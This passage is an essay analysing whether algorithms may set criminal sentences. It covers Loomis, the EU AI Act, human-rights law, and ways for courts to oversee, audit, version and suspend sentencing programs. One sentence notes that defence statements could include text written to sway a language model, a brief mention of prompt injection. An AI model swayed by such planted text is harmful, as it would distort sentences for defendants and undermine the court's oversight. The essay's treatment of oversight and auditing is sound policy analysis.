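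Adding a human seems to remove most of the resistance to algorithmic decisions. In two experiments reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an account of the research for a seminar, the researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief.

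Adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair, but viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much like human ones.

These results count against autonomous sentencing and mostly in favour of advisory algorithms, but they also show that public approval is poor evidence that a judge is really deciding. The 2026 study warns of "human-washing", in which nominal human review makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. A court could satisfy many people by having a judge glance at Cole's file and sign his sentence, even if she had not written the reasons for it, chosen its severity or looked for anything unusual in his case.

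## What the law permits and how a sentencing algorithm could be overseen

Most of the rules that apply to sentencing algorithms were written to regulate something else, such as risk scores, personal data or court software in general. Nearly all of them let a program advise a judge, but they differ on whether it may decide the sentence. Few include a way to check whether a judge who signs a program's sentences has reached her own decisions.

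### The secret score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to using a car without its owner's consent, and prosecutors dropped the other charges on terms that let the judge consider them when sentencing.

The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor relied on the scores anyway. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision.

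He asked for a new sentencing hearing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out his three objections:

1. Defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing, but the vendor kept its formula secret, so he couldn't check the score.
2. Defendants have a right to an individual sentence, but the score describes a group.
3. COMPAS takes sex into account, so the score partly punished him for being a man.

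The court rejected all three. In response to the first, it said Loomis could check what went into the score, because the report listed 21 questions with their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. Loomis could have corrected the number of arrests if it was wrong, but he had no way to find out whether the formula gave those arrests too much weight.

The court agreed that COMPAS can identify only high-risk groups, but thought this acceptable if the judge also considers facts about the individual. It also noted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. Loomis had not argued that using sex denied him equal protection of the law. That claim might have been stronger, since in 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men, even though the state had statistics to justify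 it.

A judge in Wisconsin may therefore consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain what else supports the sentence, and the pre-sentence report must carry written warnings:

- The vendor has kept secret how it weighs the facts.
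- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Its developers made it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply because the court also lets judges use a low score to keep someone out of prison. Suppose two men commit the same burglary and the judge is inclined to jail both. One has a low score, so she gives him probation and sends the other to prison. The second man is in prison because his score wasn't low, although the judge used the scores only in a way that the court approves.

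The warnings are also hard to act on. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate minority offenders' risk doesn't learn by how much, so she can't tell whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or a four.

Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but people often misjudge what influenced them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to set out meaningful reasoning about the tool on the record, which would help an appeal court. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

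The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it concerns a risk score rather than a program that sets the length of a sentence. But the court said that letting a score determine the sentence would raise constitutional problems, and Wisconsin law requires an "explained judicial reasoning process" for every sentence. A Wisconsin court therefore probably could not let a program sentence someone on its own.

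### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes special duties on a longer list of uses it calls high-risk. The list in *Annex III* includes systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. A separate entry covers risk assessment tools that law enforcement authorities use to predict reoffending.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples of court software, though none that sets a sentence. If we apply the examples to sentencing, the results are probably these:

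| What the program does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Searches past burglary sentences by keyword | No |
| Picks similar cases by analysing the facts of Cole's | Yes |
| Recommends 14 months, or drafts the judgment | Yes |
| Checks the judge's draft for facts she has not addressed | No, if it does nothing more |

Requiring a judge to approve the output would not change these answers. The Commission says that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human. Splitting a program into harmless-looking parts wouldn't work either, because the Commission would assess linked parts as one system.

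The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems, but providers must assess and reduce the risks and make sure that the system performs as intended. Article 14 also requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a judge to decide every case.

The clearest statement on whether an algorithm may decide a sentence is *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act, which says that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts to interpret a law but don't impose duties by themselves. The binding text mentions only systems that "assist" a court, but a court would probably use the recital to reject the absurd conclusion that a program replacing the judge is therefore not high-risk. The Act thus allows advice and is plainly against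 autonomous sentencing, though it doesn't expressly ban it.

High-risk systems of this kind don't have to comply yet. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that the deadline is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the Act originally set.

### Decisions by a machine alone

An older EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, comes closer to a ban. It governs how criminal justice authorities use personal data, and its Article 11 forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have an adverse legal effect on someone, as a prison sentence does. But it makes an exception if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

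A national parliament could therefore let a program sentence burglars, provided that each burglar could ask for a person to intervene. The directive doesn't specify how much that person must do. Resentencing the burglar from scratch would surely be enough, but only checking whether the sentence was manifestly excessive might not be.

The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, since a judge's signature makes a decision look partly human. But in *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule in the general data protection law. It held that a company made an automated decision by producing a credit score if a bank drew strongly on that score when deciding whether to lend. If courts read the 2016 directive in the same way, a judge who nearly always adopted the program's figure would not make the sentence lawful by signing it. The legal test would then be much like Thomsen's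 test for autonomous use, which depends on what ordinarily determines the sentence.

### A right to a human judge

Britain has left the EU, so Cole can't rely on these EU laws, but he can still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains a similar guarantee. Neither treaty explicitly requires the tribunal to be human, probably because their drafters didn't imagine any other kind. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") argues that both treaties imply this requirement and should state it.

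In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, claims that a right to a human judge already exists, because she considers access to one necessary for an independent and impartial tribunal. She is an expert who reports to the UN but cannot make law. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never make the final decision.

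The UN committee that interprets the Covenant treats the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as absolute. If she is right that this includes a human judge, no improvement in accuracy or consistency could justify replacing one. But someone would still have to show why an independent and impartial tribunal must be human, since a program has no career to protect and no friendships with defendants. The best reply is that the people who design, train and update the program may have interests of their own. Satterthwaite warns that governments and companies could influence courts in this way.

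She would also restrict advice, since she recommends that courts never use predictive analytics as a basis for detention. Taken strictly, her recommendation would stop a judge from using a COMPAS score to send Loomis to prison, even with the Wisconsin warnings attached. It would not obviously stop a program from applying a guideline to the facts of Cole's burglary, because the program need not predict anything.

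International agreements are vaguer. Satterthwaite describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as the first binding treaty on the subject, with 16 signatories by July 2025. Countries that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and try to ensure that it doesn't undermine judicial independence or access to justice, but people disagree about whether autonomous sentencing would undermine either.

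UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) are not binding. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles and stress human oversight and the ability to audit a system. OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* adds that, under the guidelines, AI should support human judgement and not replace it. Courts need such guidance, because in a 2023 UNESCO survey cited by Satterthwaite, up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines.

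Some courts have set their own rules on AI. China's Supreme People's Court allows AI only to assist judges, but Satterthwaite reports that AI tools in Chinese courts also monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform. In India, the High Court of Kerala went further in 2025 and told the state's trial judges not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. This rules out most advice on sentences too.

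| Rule | May a program set the sentence alone? | May it advise the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | No, at least for a risk score | Yes, with warnings |
| EU AI Act | No express ban, but a recital opposes it | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Only if a law authorises it and allows human intervention | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Doesn't specify | Doesn't specify |
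| UNESCO guidelines | They advise against it | Yes |
| Satterthwaite's recommendations | No | Yes, but predictions may not justify detention |
| China's Supreme People's Court | No | Yes |
| High Court of Kerala | No | Not on the decision itself |

### What each kind of oversight catches

Most of these rules depend on people noticing a program's errors. Whether they do depends on how the court arranges its oversight, and each arrangement makes some errors easier to find than others.

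| Arrangement | Errors it tends to catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A judge signs every sentence | Absurd sentences and obvious facts that the program overlooked | Small errors, and bias visible only across many cases |
| The judge gives reasons when she departs from the figure | Facts that the program regularly overlooks | Bad figures that she follows |
| The offender can appeal | Harsh sentences that he notices and can contest | Lenient errors, and harsh ones within the usual range |
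| Judges re-sentence a random sample without seeing the program's figures | Consistent differences between the program and judges | Rare errors, and errors that judges share |
| The program runs in parallel without effect | Large errors, before they hurt anyone | How people behave once its sentences are real |
| The program decides minor offences first | Failures in daily use, at a lower cost | Errors peculiar to serious crimes |

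Satterthwaite doubts that a judge's signature achieves much. A judge can't easily look inside a program to see whether it learned from biased data, and if she repeats all its work to check the result, the program saves no time. Signing is therefore a poor check on the program's weights, but it is a reasonable check on the facts, because those take much less time to review. A judge can see in a minute, for example, that the program has recorded Cole's crowbar as a weapon.

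Judges' reasons for departing from the program's figure are useful to its designers. If 40 of 200 judges who depart from it mention that the offender has just started drug treatment, the designers learn that the program gives treatment too little weight, or that judges give it too much. But if judges must write reasons only when they depart, following the program is less work. Satterthwaite cites an earlier UNESCO guide that warns that judges may end up explaining why they rejected the program's answer instead of why their own is right. A court could reduce the pressure to follow the program by asking for reasons in a random selection of cases, whether or not the judge followed the figure.

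The rate of overrides can also help show whether officers are considering each case. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes the state's corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases. If that figure is right, an officer who considered every case would have about a 1 in 200 chance of agreeing with 50 scores in a row. Such a run would be a good reason to ask how the officer was reading the files, although it would not prove that any of the scores was wrong.

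An appeal against a program's sentence can help more people than an appeal against a judge's. Suppose Cole's appeal reveals that the program treats every screwdriver as a weapon. If the court has kept a record of each case, it can find and correct every sentence that mistake lengthened. It can hardly do the same when a judge has misunderstood something, because nobody knows which of her other sentences were affected. But somebody has to appeal first, and a man serving ten weeks may be released before the court hears his appeal.

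For a blind sample, the court would send perhaps one case in 20 to a judge who doesn't know what sentence the program gave. Her disagreement in a single case means little, but over many cases the quirks of individual judges largely cancel out. If those quirks typically shift a sentence by six months, about 280 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting that the program is on average one month harsher than judges.

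The same sample is much worse at finding rare errors. A fault that affects one sentence in 1,000 has about a 24% chance of appearing among 280 cases. The court would also have to decide beforehand which of the two sentences the offender will serve. The shorter one seems best, because then nobody would get a longer sentence from being in the sample.

Bagaric and Wolf proposed running a program in parallel, so that it produces a sentence for every case while judges sentence as usual without seeing the result. This allows thousands of comparisons at no risk to defendants, but it can't show how people will adapt once the program's sentences count. Prosecutors who know that a "weapon" adds six months may start to describe more tools as weapons, and defence statements could include text written to sway a language model. A parallel run also can't show what happens to offenders after the program's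 sentences, since nobody serves them.

A court might begin with offences for which the program can only impose fines. There are many such cases, and a mistaken fine does less harm than a mistaken extra year in prison. But small mistakes may go uncorrected for longer, because few people will pay a lawyer to challenge a £200 fine. Success with fines would also be weak evidence that the program can choose between five years and eight for a robbery.

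Satterthwaite objects that a small case can matter a lot to someone with little money, and that such people should not have to give up a human decision. Her example is small claims in civil courts, but the point also applies to fines. A court could answer this objection by letting anyone reject the program's sentence and have a judge make a new decision. But many people will accept a fine they should have challenged if the program's sentence comes today and the judge's takes five months, or if judges punish people for asking.

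### Auditing for a difference between groups

None of these arrangements reliably reveals a modest difference in how a program treats two groups. Someone has to look for it, with enough cases. Suppose the program would in the long run send 30% of one group and 35% of another to prison. The number of cases an auditor needs from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

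The 1.96 limits false alarms. If the groups' true rates are the same, the audit will report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 30% and 35%:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

So the auditor needs about 1,370 cases from each group. With only 300 from each, the audit would miss the difference about three times out of four, and the court might report finding no evidence of bias. Even the full audit would detect a true gap of two percentage points only about a fifth of the time, though a gap that size means 200 more people in prison out of every 10,000.

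Small minorities are harder to protect this way. If a group with the higher rate makes up 5% of offenders, the auditor needs about 750 people from it and 14,200 others, or roughly three years of cases in a court that sentences 5,000 people a year. Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

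A gap of five points would not prove bias, because one group may have committed more serious crimes. Comparing only similar crimes helps, but it excludes many cases. If a fifth of the cases are suitable, the auditor must start with about 6,900 from each group. The auditor can also rerun the same cases with only the offender's ethnicity changed. This requires far fewer cases but misses bias that works through stand-ins for ethnicity, such as addresses. An audit needs both methods, and some of the work requires direct access to the program.

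### Who controls the program

Cole needs to see which facts the program used and to test how changing one would affect his sentence. If removing the crowbar takes off four months, his lawyer knows to argue about the crowbar. An auditor also needs the training data, the program itself and a log of every sentence it has given.

Vendors often resist disclosing how their programs work. Satterthwaite describes ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system whose evidence courts have admitted in 200 American criminal cases, while its developers claimed that its source code was a trade secret. An auditor could examine a secret program under a promise of confidentiality, but the defendant would then have to trust the auditor. A court can avoid this conflict by refusing to buy a program whose workings it can't disclose.

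Even the program that draws the random sample needs outside scrutiny. If a court's own officials could choose which sentences judges re-examine, they could steer the audit away from the sentencing algorithm's mistakes. Poland uses software to assign cases to judges at random, and Satterthwaite reports that one draw gave 56 cases to a single judge and few or none to others. There may be an innocent explanation, but outsiders couldn't check because the authorities had not published the source code. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice about the system.

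Independent validation means that someone other than the seller tests the program, preferably on local cases. Where a program is tested and what it predicts both matter, as tests of COMPAS show. The Wisconsin Supreme Court describes a New York study that found COMPAS's predictions satisfactory, and a 2007 California report that found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. In a second California study, in 2010, its general scale scored 0.70 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This met the usual standard, but the scale for violence did not. Wisconsin was meanwhile using COMPAS without having tested it on its own population.

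The EU's AI Act regulates court software less strictly than its language about high risk suggests, because providers may assess their own compliance without a check by an outside body. A court that wanted an independent test would have to require one in its contract. Even then, the testers would have no list of sentences known to be just against which to check the program's figures.

Approval means little if the vendor can change the program afterwards. Jin and colleagues designed theirs to adjust its weights after every judgment, so no one could say which version a court had approved. A court could require fixed versions, updated perhaps once a year. Before each update, it would run the old and new versions on the same 5,000 past cases and publish the differences. It would need to report more than the average change, because if half the sentences rose by three months and half fell by three,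 the average would stay the same even though every sentence had changed.

Updating a sentencing program can amount to changing the law. The defendant in *Peugh v. United States* (2013) committed bank fraud when the federal Guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. By the time a court sentenced him, they recommended 70 to 87, and he got 70. The Supreme Court held that this violated the ban on retroactive punishment, even though the Guidelines were by then only advisory. An American court that used a program might therefore have to keep old versions of it, so that it could sentence people under the one in force when they committed their crimes.

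The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them in advance. A vendor could get approval for a method of updating, and the system's weights could then change without anyone approving the new ones. It would be safer to require that whoever has the authority to set sentences approve any change that lengthens them.

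Someone must also have the power to switch the program off. Satterthwaite thinks judges should decide whether courts adopt such tools, because a government could otherwise use them to control the courts. A minister with that power might turn off a lenient program shortly before an election. But judges might reject a good program to protect their own discretion. One solution is for the legislature to set the program's values while senior judges decide whether it works well enough to use.

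Before the program starts, the court should decide what would be grounds for suspending it. For example, the court might suspend the program if the blind sample showed it giving burglars two months more than judges would. Agreeing on a threshold is much harder after the result is known, when one side wants to keep the program and the other wants to drop it. Any senior judge could be allowed to suspend the program, while restarting it could require an independent test.

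The vendor should not be able to switch off a court's sentencing algorithm, because a dispute over an unpaid bill could then stop the court from sentencing anyone. Satterthwaite warns governments against contracts that cut off access to their own data and systems if they stop paying a licence fee.

The power to suspend a program is also of little use unless judges can take over its cases. If a program decides 9,500 of 10,000 cases a year and judges decide the other 500, suspending it would multiply the judges' work by 20. Satterthwaite fears that judges who rely on AI may lose the ability to reason through a case themselves. The blind sample would keep some judges in practice. But a government that had cut the number of judges to save money might leave a faulty program running because it had no other way to sentence people.
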